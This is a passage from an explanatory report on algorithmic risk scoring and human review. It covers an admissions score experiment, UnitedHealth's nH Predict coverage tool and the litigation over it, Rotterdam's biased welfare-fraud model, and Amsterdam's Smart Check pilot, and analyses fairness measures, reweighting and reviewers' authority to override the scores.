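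Lee and colleagues can rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. So few of these applicants got in that one extra point would raise a person's chance of admission by about a quarter. The experiment therefore shows that the score did not dominate decisions, but it can't rule out a smaller effect.

The result could mean that officers paid little attention to the scores, or that they used them but disregarded modest differences. It doesn't show that officers corrected the models' mistakes, since a reviewer who never looked at the scores would produce the same result. Because every applicant had a score, the experiment can't show whether having one changed how officers read applications.

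Several working conditions may have helped officers judge for themselves. They were experienced, and they read recommendation letters and school counsellors' reports that the models never received. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where to look and never accepted, rejected or rerouted anyone because of it. But the officers were also under time pressure because application numbers were rising.

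### nH Predict and nursing-home cover

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people. After a hospital stay, a patient may need rehabilitation in a nursing home, and the insurer decides how long to pay for it. UnitedHealth, which sells these plans, owns naviHealth, the developer of a tool called nH Predict. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with about six million other patients in a database.

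STAT, a health and science news outlet, investigated the tool in 2023. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm projected. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a HEALTH CARE un-covered newsletter article critical of the company, adds that staff who missed this target in 2023 risked discipline, whatever the patient's own doctor said.

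For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, an employee who approved even one extra day would have missed it. If it applied to an average over many patients, the employee could have approved extra days for one patient only by keeping others below their estimates. Either way, a reviewer who thought the tool was generally too strict could not have met the target while acting on that belief.

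The company disputes that the tool has this role. In CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, a naviHealth spokesperson says that nH Predict doesn't make coverage determinations. He describes it as a guide for telling providers what care a patient may need, and says that coverage decisions follow federal criteria and the terms of the plan.

The company's description and the reported target could both be accurate. An insurer can call a tool a guide in its official procedures and still let it determine when payment stops, if managers judge employees by how closely they follow it. Settling this would require records of how often employees departed from the estimate and what happened to them when they did.

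### The lawsuit and the 90 percent figure

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. One patient, Gene Lokken, was a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who had broken his leg and ankle. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint alleges that nH Predict overrode doctors' judgement. According to Thubron's *UnitedHealthcare accused of using AI that denies critical medical care coverage*, it also alleges that the tool failed to account for patients' other illnesses.

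The lawsuit's most quoted claim is that the tool has a 90 percent error rate. That number is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed, and the complaint says only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information on whether the other 9,980 denials were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so 90 percent may be too high an estimate for all denials. But some people with equally strong cases may be too ill to appeal or may not know how.

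*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the US health department's inspector general, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of those. About 17 percent of all denials were therefore reversed, and most of the rest were never reviewed on appeal. NaviHealth denied 14 percent of the requests it handled for insurers, compared with 11 percent for insurers that handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97 percent of naviHealth's appealed denials.

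These numbers suggest that something was wrong with the first round of decisions. But they don't show how accurate nH Predict is, because they concern whether patients could enter a facility, while the tool estimates how long patients should stay.

In February 2025, the court dismissed several claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contractual promises about how it would make coverage decisions. For that argument, it matters who or what made the decisions, as well as whether they were medically right. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents, granting at least part of the families' requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the order includes documents about how the company built nH Predict and whether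 it intended the tool to replace doctors.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies nearly all the allegations. It admits that Lokken went into hospital with the two fractures and that his plan did not cover his care after the denial. It also notes that the court has not certified the case as a class action, which would let the families sue on behalf of other patients. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), issued three days earlier, gave the families until 14 October to disclose their expert witnesses. The court had not yet ruled on what part nH Predict played in coverage decisions.

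### Information, time and authority

The table compares what reviewers had to work with in each setting. The entry on authority for nH Predict rests on press reports.

| | Information from outside the system | Time | Authority to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobindex | Their own search of the CV database | About 106 CVs viewed per job, with less time in busy periods | Free to skip the list |
| Allegheny County | The call and the county's original records | Enough to consult the records | Free in most cases, but needed approval to decline a "mandatory" one |
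| Trial by Grimon and Mills | The new allegation, family records and colleagues' views | Minutes per family | Full |
| College admissions | Recommendation letters and counsellors' reports | Under pressure from rising application numbers | Full, with no score thresholds |
| nH Predict | Potentially the patient's records and the doctor's opinion | Unknown | Reportedly limited by the 1 percent target |

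The social workers in the trial had only minutes for each family, and their decisions still improved, so the time available for review doesn't explain why some results were better than others. Reviewers must still need some minimum amount of time, though. Cigna, another insurer, faces a lawsuit over a system that, according to the complaint, let its doctors deny claims in batches at a rate of about one a second, which is too fast for anyone to consult a patient's records.

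Outside information seems more important. The Allegheny screeners could respond to a wrong score because the call and the original records contained information that the tool had got wrong or left out. This would have been much harder with only the bank employee's screen. The professionals in the European experiment had no outside information either, and their choices were no better than chance.

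The nH Predict case differs from the others mainly in how much authority reviewers have to depart from the estimate. The patient's records and a doctor's opinion may not help an employee who would be penalized for departing from it. Needing a supervisor's approval is a milder obstacle, and Allegheny's screeners still declined about a third of the cases marked mandatory.

The comparison can only suggest causes, because the settings differ in many other ways and each study measured something different. No study has measured how employees used the nH Predict estimates. An employer could learn more by varying one condition at a time, such as by requiring approval for overrides in some teams but not others.

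Giving reviewers more authority can also make decisions less fair. Lee and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Alex Albright of a Kentucky bail reform that gave judges a recommended default based on a risk score. Judges could depart from it, and they imposed harsher conditions than the default more often on Black defendants than on comparable white ones, which widened the racial gap in pretrial detention.

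## Rotterdam: what opening a welfare fraud model revealed

The Dutch city of Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and regularly checks whether they are still entitled to them. From 2017 to 2021, it used a machine-learning model to help choose whom to check. The model gave every recipient a risk score between 0 and 1, and the city ranked them by score. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that later obtained the model, the city typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores. It also picked some people at random and others by theme, such as all the men in one postcode.

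### What a high score led to

According to *Re-examining benefit recipients* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city invited the highest-scoring people to an interview unless, for example, it had investigated them recently. An income consultant then looked into each person's situation and, rather than the score, decided whether the benefit was lawful. Consultants worked in the same way whether the model or another method had selected the person.

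The investigation was formally a re-examination, not a fraud inquiry, but small errors could cost people their benefits, and some cases led to home visits in which investigators reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Being investigated was itself a burden, and the consultant's judgement came too late to spare innocent people from it, whereas a loan officer reviews a recommendation before it affects the applicant.

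Criticism grew in April 2021, when the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), a report on the city's algorithms. The report warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results. It also found that recipients could not properly see what part the algorithm had played in their invitation. Days later, the trade union FNV and the civil-rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the city council to stop the profiling until it was clear whether the practice could be lawful. Rotterdam decided to suspend the model that year, though the register gives early 2022 as the end of its use. The city told Lighthouse that its own tests had found bias it could not remove.

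### How journalists got the code, the model and the data

Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published their investigation in March 2023. Lighthouse says in *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) that it sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code.

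The code came with a list of the model's variables, the city's evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. These showed what inputs the model used and how the city had built and tested it. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* describes the partial audit possible at this stage, which covered data quality, reliability, transparency and accuracy.

The reporters later obtained the model file after months of negotiation, with a court case in prospect. They could then use it to calculate a score for any fictional person.

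Rotterdam refused to release the **training data**, citing privacy, and sent a web page of charts instead. The page's source code turned out to contain the records of 12,707 people the city had previously investigated, without their names or postcodes. The records gave the reporters realistic people to test the model on and showed whom it had learned from, but not which of those people had broken the rules. Feathers points out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that it took six years from the model's launch, and a stroke of luck, for the public to get a full picture of it.

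### From a caseworker's note to a score

The 2021 version of the model used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood, financial problems, the length of a person's last relationship and how often they had emailed the city. About 20 concerned language, and another 54 were caseworkers' subjective assessments, according to the joint article by Lighthouse and WIRED that the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

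The model recorded a comment field as 1 if a caseworker had typed anything in it and 0 if it was blank, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that the model used their comments to calculate risk scores.

Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), a report on developing the model with the consulting firm Accenture, describes a trial that used counts of about 1,400 common words in staff notes. The counts did not noticeably improve the predictions.

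The model learned to predict "unlawful" cases. According to the report, a past case counted as unlawful if the city had reclaimed money, or had ended or adjusted the benefit. The project team chose this broad definition because its data did not always show intent. Someone who misunderstood a form could therefore get the same label as someone who hid a second income.

Another problem was the timing of the data. An early version of the model rated people with addresses outside Rotterdam as much more likely to be receiving benefits unlawfully. But investigators had probably entered those addresses after discovering where people really lived. The team later wrote a program that restored each record to what the city knew just before the investigation.

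The finished model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many decision trees. It produced a score in three steps:

1. The first tree asks up to nine questions about a person, such as whether she is female or has lived at her address for more than a certain number of days. The answers lead to an end point with a number attached.
2. Each later tree does the same, but training has shaped it to correct the errors left by the trees before it.
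3. The model combines the numbers from all 500 trees and scales the result to a score between 0 and 1.

The effect of one answer on a person's score can depend on their other answers. A decision tree may send women to questions about children and men to questions about language, so being male could raise one person's score and lower another's.

### Turning a typical man into "Sara"

To show how traits add up, the reporters started with a typical 30-year-old man on welfare and changed his traits step by step to create Sara, a fictional single mother. The model's riskiest rank was 30,000, and anyone above about 27,000 was likely to face an investigation.

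| Change | Places moved | New rank | Rise in score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical man | – | 16,815 | – |
| Female | 4,542 | 21,357 | 0.41 |
| Has two children | 2,134 | 23,491 | 0.22 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 | 0.45 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 | 0.48 |

The ranks are approximate because Lighthouse didn't have the scores of all 30,000 recipients. It generated a list from a bell curve with the mean and spread that the city had supplied. The last column uses the same curve to convert ranks back into differences in score. Struggling to pay bills raised Sara's score the most but moved her up the fewest places, because there are fewer people to overtake near the top.

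The size of each step also depends on the order of the changes. On average, being female added 0.022 to the score of someone without children, but 0.018 to a parent's.

Lighthouse gave every person in the training data traits similar to Sara's and set their age to 28. Just over 28 percent then fell in the high-risk group, almost three times the normal 10 percent. Most people still stayed below the high-risk threshold because of their other 300 or so variables.

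### Changing one trait for everyone

A single invented person can be unusual, so Lighthouse also altered one trait at a time across the whole dataset. For gender, it made two copies of the training data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both. Nothing else differed between the copies. The test asks whether

**P(high risk | female, *C* = *c*) = P(high risk | male, *C* = *c*)**

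where *C* stands for all the other characteristics. Lighthouse counted the top 10 percent of scores as high risk, as the city did in its own code.

Real women scored about 0.01 higher than real men on average. When only gender changed, the difference grew to almost 0.02, so other characteristics had partly offset the effect of gender. Lighthouse calculated that women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group.

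Parenthood showed the opposite pattern. Parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the dataset. But when Lighthouse changed only parenthood, people with one child were over-represented by a factor of just 1.09. Most of the difference came from things that tend to accompany parenthood, such as a past relationship.

Language had a much larger effect than gender. People were about 2.2 times as likely to be rated high risk with all the language variables set to poor Dutch as with them set to good Dutch. Poor Dutch can be a proxy for ethnicity, but the model did not treat all migrant groups alike. Turkish speakers were under-represented in the high-risk group. About half the people in the data had language code 0, and the city did not know what it meant.

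Age had the largest effect on scores. Changing age alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, so the higher scores for young people were based on very little evidence.

### Was the model accurate?

Internal documents showed that the model was 50 percent better than random selection at finding unlawful benefits. About 21 percent of randomly selected recipients had some irregularity, so the model would find irregularities in roughly 31 of every 100 people it selected, and the other 69 would be investigated needlessly. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who examined the city's evaluation for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing".

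That seems too harsh for the version the city tested in 2017. Investigators examined 151 people with high scores and 101 chosen at random, without knowing who was in which group. They ended or reclaimed benefits in 40.4 percent of the high-scoring cases and 30.7 percent of the random ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). But they ended benefits altogether in 22.5 percent of the high-scoring cases and 8.9 percent of the random ones, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

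The test also showed that 8 percent of the high-scoring group had left welfare for work or study before the investigations began, compared with 3 percent of the random group. The project team suspected that frequent contact with the city was a sign of both trouble and success, and that the model had learned only the link to trouble.

### What each kind of access revealed

Lighthouse's main evidence of discrimination came from running altered profiles through the model and comparing their scores. This needs only black-box access, although Lighthouse describes its work as taking the model apart from the inside out rather than just analysing inputs and outputs. The reporters needed the model file because the city offered no other way to run the model.

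The table shows the least access that could have produced each finding.

| Finding | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Changing gender, age or Dutch skills changes a person's score | Black-box queries |
| Parents are over-represented, but mostly for other reasons | Black-box queries and records of real people |
| Almost nobody under 27 was in the training data | Training data |
| The city had written a test for bias | Code |
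| Men and women can follow different branches of a tree | Model file |
| The model was only moderately better than random selection | The city's evaluations |
| Whether the groups it flagged broke the rules more often | Investigation results by group, which the city withheld |

The findings of a black-box test also depend on which inputs the tester can change. A tester who could type comments into a caseworker's screen would see that praise and criticism produced the same score. If the tester could submit only the 315 numbers the model receives, they would see the effect of a 1 or a 0 but would not learn that a 1 could stand for either kind of comment.

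The code and data made the queries much better. Many variables depend on each other. For example, a person recorded as a parent must have at least one child. Lighthouse found more than 130 such rules by studying the code and the training data. Without these rules, a tester could easily have submitted profiles of people who could not exist and drawn conclusions from meaningless scores.

*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that the city could have identified the model's bias against migrant mothers before running it. The paper draws on the history of Dutch welfare policy and a list of the model's indicators in a public letter by the responsible alderman. The list was reason enough to test for bias, but it couldn't show whether each variable would raise or lower the score. In the city's 2017 test, women made up a smaller share of the high-scoring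 group (44 percent) than of all recipients (53 percent), but the version that Lighthouse examined, from the same project, penalised women.

Official descriptions can be a poor substitute for examining the model itself. The English version of the register entry still states that the algorithm did not process age or health status, but age was by far the most important variable, and the inputs included people's mental-health history.

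### The city's response and the limits of the findings

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings of bias and said its own tests had led it to similar conclusions. The city had changed the selection of variables four times before withdrawing the model. It agreed that the Dutch-language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but noted that some residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. It confirmed that it had never run the bias test in its code, although it had run similar ones.

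Rotterdam tried to develop a replacement but gave up because it could not rule out bias related to nationality or origin. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer welfare model of its own. In October 2025, Rotterdam was revising its rules for algorithms, partly in response to the audit office's report and the EU's AI Act (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025).

The most important limit on Lighthouse's findings is that they lack investigation results for each group. Without them, nobody outside the city could calculate false positive rates or check calibration, the two measures at the centre of the COMPAS dispute. Young people or parents might actually have had more irregularities. Even the investigation results would have needed careful interpretation, because the city had chosen whom to investigate partly from tips and themed checks.

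The training data also differed from the welfare population. About half the people in it had broken the rules, compared with about 21 percent in a random sample, and scores in the training data tended to be higher. Lighthouse based its high-risk threshold on these scores, so it probably underestimated how many people with a given profile the city would have flagged. When everyone's data was changed to describe a migrant mother, 26 percent scored above Lighthouse's threshold, but nearly 50 percent scored above an estimate of the city's actual threshold.

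Changing one trait can also produce unlikely profiles, such as someone over 60 with a young child. Lighthouse repeated its tests on artificial records and got mostly similar results. But it tested only the last version of the model, which the city retrained every year. About 70 percent of the variables were the same as in the first version.

People may also disagree about which effects are unfair. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) sets out an independent committee's advice on the Rotterdam case. The committee rejected gender, number of children, low literacy and assertiveness as grounds for selecting someone, but considered age acceptable if the city managed the risks.

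### What one flagged file could show

The city's data team planned to send the welfare department a list with three columns: a sequence number, an ID and the risk score. The team warned that the scores were hard to interpret and should not be used for further analysis. In the 2017 test, staff checked the list before anyone began investigating and removed 242 of the 700 names, mostly because a person's benefit had ended or was suspended. This check therefore could not have revealed that the model favoured older people.

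An investigator with a single flagged file could find a wrong address or undeclared income. In the version of the model that Lighthouse examined, being a woman added almost 0.02 to the score on average, and a friendly comment counted the same as a hostile one, but the investigator could not have learned this from the file. Comparing the results from flagged and random files would not have helped much either. Going by the 2017 test, 20 flagged files would lead to about 8 cases of ended or reclaimed benefits, and 20 random files to about 6.

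An easier pattern to spot was that everyone in the high-scoring group already appeared in the city's fraud records, sometimes only because of a tip, compared with 31 percent of the random group. The chance that five randomly chosen people would all have such a record is about 1 in 370, so five flagged files could have made an investigator suspicious. The project team noticed the pattern and warned that the model might keep sending investigators back to the same people. But the investigators in the test had received the two groups mixed together, which kept the score from influencing their judgement but also prevented them from seeing what the flagged files had in common.

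Even with access to the model, an investigator could not have found a simple reason for one person's selection. El Aazani and colleagues point out that the city could only have told a resident how many of the model's trees had selected them for their age and how many for their living arrangements. They considered this explanation too complex for anyone to challenge and advised cities to use simpler methods.

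## Amsterdam: a welfare model built openly and corrected for bias

The committee that advised on the Rotterdam case wanted cities to use models simple enough for residents to challenge. Amsterdam was already building such a model, Smart Check, which its welfare department began developing in 2019 to select welfare applications for closer examination. Unlike Rotterdam's model, which scored people already receiving benefits, Smart Check scored applicants.

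At the time, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit homes unannounced. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to do the first screening, send fewer people to investigators and be right more often about those it sent. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

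The city was also unusually open. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city supplied them immediately. Privacy law kept it from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real data and sent back totals for each group. Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that, as far as the newsroom knows, this arrangement was the first of its kind. The reporters had to trust the totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. But the totals showed how often the model was wrong about each group, information that Rotterdam had withheld.

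### How Smart Check added up a score

Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, including any earlier benefits, the value of their assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type that gives each fact its own contribution and adds the contributions together. *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced a software package for such models, gives the formula:

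***g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)**

Each *x*ⱼ is one fact about the applicant, and the function *f*ⱼ converts it into points. β₀ is a starting value that is the same for everyone. E[*y*] is the predicted probability that the application needs investigating, and *g* converts this probability to the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which points can be added.

Training calculates the points one fact at a time. As *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) explains, the procedure fits a small decision tree to the first fact, then fits another to the second fact to reduce the remaining error. After the last fact, it returns to the first and repeats the cycle many times.

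Here is an invented applicant:

| Part of the score | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | +0.10 |
| Received benefits before | +0.35 |
| Assets | −0.25 |
| Three addresses on file | +0.30 |
| The other 12 facts together | −0.20 |
| **Total** | **+0.30** |

A total of 0.30 corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^−0.30), or 0.57. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, so it would flag this one. If a single address contributed −0.05 points instead, the total would be −0.05 and the score 0.49, and the application would go through without an investigation.

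An examiner could read all this from one file. In Rotterdam's model, the effect of one answer could depend on many others, but here three addresses add 0.30 for everyone. Some explainable boosting machines also have terms for pairs of facts, which makes them a little harder to read. The table still doesn't show whether the model treats men and women alike, since gender could influence the score through facts such as assets or addresses.

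### The first test

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

The city judged fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by the total number of people in that group. Officials reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that should fall evenly across groups.

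The first model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, who instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the first model:

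| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes. The city rejected this last measure because it considered it a measure of the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups.

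The city's choice also has a weakness. The figures in the table imply that 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the others needed investigating. If a corrected model wrongly flagged 14 percent of each group, it would flag 26 percent of the Dutch applicants who didn't need investigating and 35 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who didn't. The city would have met its target, but among applicants who didn't need investigating, those who weren't Dutch would still be about 30 percent more likely to be flagged for it.

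### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting, which makes some training examples count for more than others. A common method compares how many examples of each kind there are with how many there would be if nationality and outcome were unrelated. Suppose a city has 400 past investigations, half of them of people with a Western nationality:

| Nationality and outcome | People | Weight | Weighted total |
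|---|---|---|---|
| Western, needed investigating | 80 | 1.25 | 100 |
| Western, did not | 120 | 0.83 | 100 |
| Non-Western, needed investigating | 120 | 0.83 | 100 |
| Non-Western, did not | 80 | 1.25 | 100 |

If nationality and outcome were unrelated, each row would have 100 people, so the weight for the first row is 100/80, or 1.25. During training, a mistake about one of these people counts 1.25 times as much as an ordinary mistake. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions.

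Weighting can weaken a proxy without removing it from the model. Suppose 150 of the 200 non-Western people had several addresses, compared with 50 of the 200 Western people, but within each group the number of addresses made no difference to whether someone needed investigating. Before weighting, 110 of the 200 people with several addresses needed investigating (55 percent), compared with 90 of the other 200 (45 percent). The model would add points for having several addresses, even though this is only a proxy for nationality. After weighting, the figure is 50 percent for both, so the model would no longer add the points.

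In testing, Amsterdam's correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

The city had corrected only for nationality, though, and men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other people, and the gap widened. The city hadn't checked for this, and Lighthouse found it later. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew.

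Lighthouse says such trade-offs are mathematically guaranteed, so improving one measure always worsens another. That claim is stronger than the arithmetic behind the COMPAS dispute supports, because a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once.

Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate advising the city, also objected that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postcodes. Such bias is harder to detect in smaller groups.

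### The live pilot

In 2023, the city piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. City records date the pilot from April to July or August, while Lighthouse dates it from June to August, so it lasted between three and five months.

According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee first checked whether a flagged application needed investigating. If it did, a second employee investigated and a third made the final decision, so a flag didn't lead directly to a refusal. Staff handling unflagged applications could also refer them for investigation.

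According to the register, the city drew up work instructions against relying too much on the model and trained employees to use its information, but the register doesn't quote the instructions. The city also told the public there that the model treated groups more equally than the existing method on almost all sensitive characteristics and selected applications better than an employee could. If examiners were told the same, they had little reason to look for bias against women or Dutch nationals. The entry still listed these advantages when the city last changed it in September 2025, two years after the model went out of use.

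The pilot was biased against women, who were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and against Dutch nationals, who were more likely to be wrongly flagged than people of other nationalities.

| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Gender more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model, in testing | Almost equal | Men |
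| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women |

Accounts of the model's effectiveness conflict. Lighthouse found that the number of investigations mostly went up, while the applications the model flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those flagged by caseworkers. According to an account on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive.

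The pilot's design makes this hard to settle. The Pulitzer Center article says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse says that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city without a comparison. Both descriptions might have arisen because, according to the register, employees checked the flagged applications afterwards. But a check by someone who knows about the flag isn't an independent screening. In a fair comparison, caseworkers and the model would have screened the same applications separately, and investigators wouldn't have known which of them had flagged an application.

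### Why the correction did not last

The extra investigations are the easiest result to explain. More than half of the people in the training data had needed investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the people the model was meant to assess. A model trained on such data overestimates the risk of ordinary applicants.

Suppose half the people in the training data needed investigating but only 10 percent of live applicants did, and nothing else differed. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. In the live population the odds would be a ninth of that, or 0.14, a probability of about 12 percent. An official who took the score at face value would think an applicant with that score more likely than not to need investigating, but about seven in eight such applicants would not. Lighthouse also concludes that the threshold was too low and says the city could easily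 have raised it.

The reversal is harder to explain, though small numbers may account for some of it. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women. That is a 22 percent relative difference, but only 80 men and 98 women would have been wrongly flagged. The gap would be 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Detecting it reliably would take about 3,200 men and 3,200 women, four times as many people as the pilot had. If the model wrongly flagged 20 percent of the men instead, the same relative difference would be statistically significant. The 22 percent figure alone doesn't show which example is closer to the pilot. For nationality, Lighthouse describes the Dutch share of false positives as substantially higher. If the gap was that large, chance is a weaker explanation for it.

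The applicants may also have changed. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) points out that standard methods judge fairness on a fixed population, so their results may not hold for a different one. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines one such change, in which the share of a group with the predicted trait rises or falls, but the data the model uses follow the same pattern as before among people with the trait and among people without it. The paper proves that each group's error rates then stay the same, while some other measures change.

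Amsterdam's false positive share is one of the measures that can change, because it equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of people who don't need investigating. The corrected model imagined earlier wrongly flagged 14 percent of both groups. If only 10 percent of live applicants in each group needed investigating, it would wrongly flag 24 percent of Dutch applicants and 31 percent of non-Dutch applicants. That would undo the correction, but non-Dutch applicants would fare worse, whereas in the pilot Dutch applicants did. So on these figures, a fall in the share of people who needed investigating can't explain the reversal by itself.

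Overcorrection doesn't fully explain it either. The weights might have pushed the model too far against Dutch nationals, although the tests didn't show this. But the city never used weights to correct for gender, and in testing the corrected model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. Something else must have differed between the test and the pilot, unless the gender gap was chance. Live applicants may have had different combinations of assets, addresses and past benefits, but the published results don't show whether they did.

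Labels from earlier investigations could also have contributed. The city admitted that deciding whether a case was "investigation-worthy" involved subjective judgement. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whom the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to associate that group with more fraud.

The same judgements determined which flags counted as wrong. If investigators looking at equally untidy files were quicker to find a problem when the applicant was not Dutch, fewer flags on non-Dutch applicants would count as mistakes, and Dutch applicants would seem to receive more of the wrong flags. That fits the results for both the caseworkers and the pilot. It fits the first model's test less well, because investigators there found more wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants.

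Random checks would help to separate these explanations, because they include people whom neither a caseworker nor a model has flagged. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced a trial of random checks in a letter to the city council drafted in 2024, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*. The trial would add them to the checks based on suspicion, to find out whether bias affects enforcement. He also wrote that the city could not prevent bias completely, because everyone has it.

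The choice of fairness measure explains why the correction could succeed by that measure while the gap in false discovery rates grew. It doesn't explain the reversal, because the false positive share itself changed direction between the test and the pilot. The evidence suggests that unrepresentative training data caused the extra investigations, but it doesn't show what caused the reversal.

### Stopping Smart Check

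In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, asked the city to stop the project. It argued that analysing everyone's data was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, and that using applicants' year of birth was discriminatory. The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had distrusted the model from the start. She considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory as well.

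In early November 2023, De Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city hadn't shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing, though he accepted that the city could not say definitely that the model wasn't discriminating. Groot Wassink stopped the pilot in late November, saying he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who had worked on Smart Check, later said the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the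 city council, thought the money might have been better spent on staff to contact residents in person.

The process arguably worked. The city set out in advance what it would count as unfair, piloted the model on a limited number of real applications, found a problem and stopped before the model affected many more people. Without the pilot, Amsterdam would have had only its test results, which looked good. Rotterdam had used its model for years before withdrawing it.

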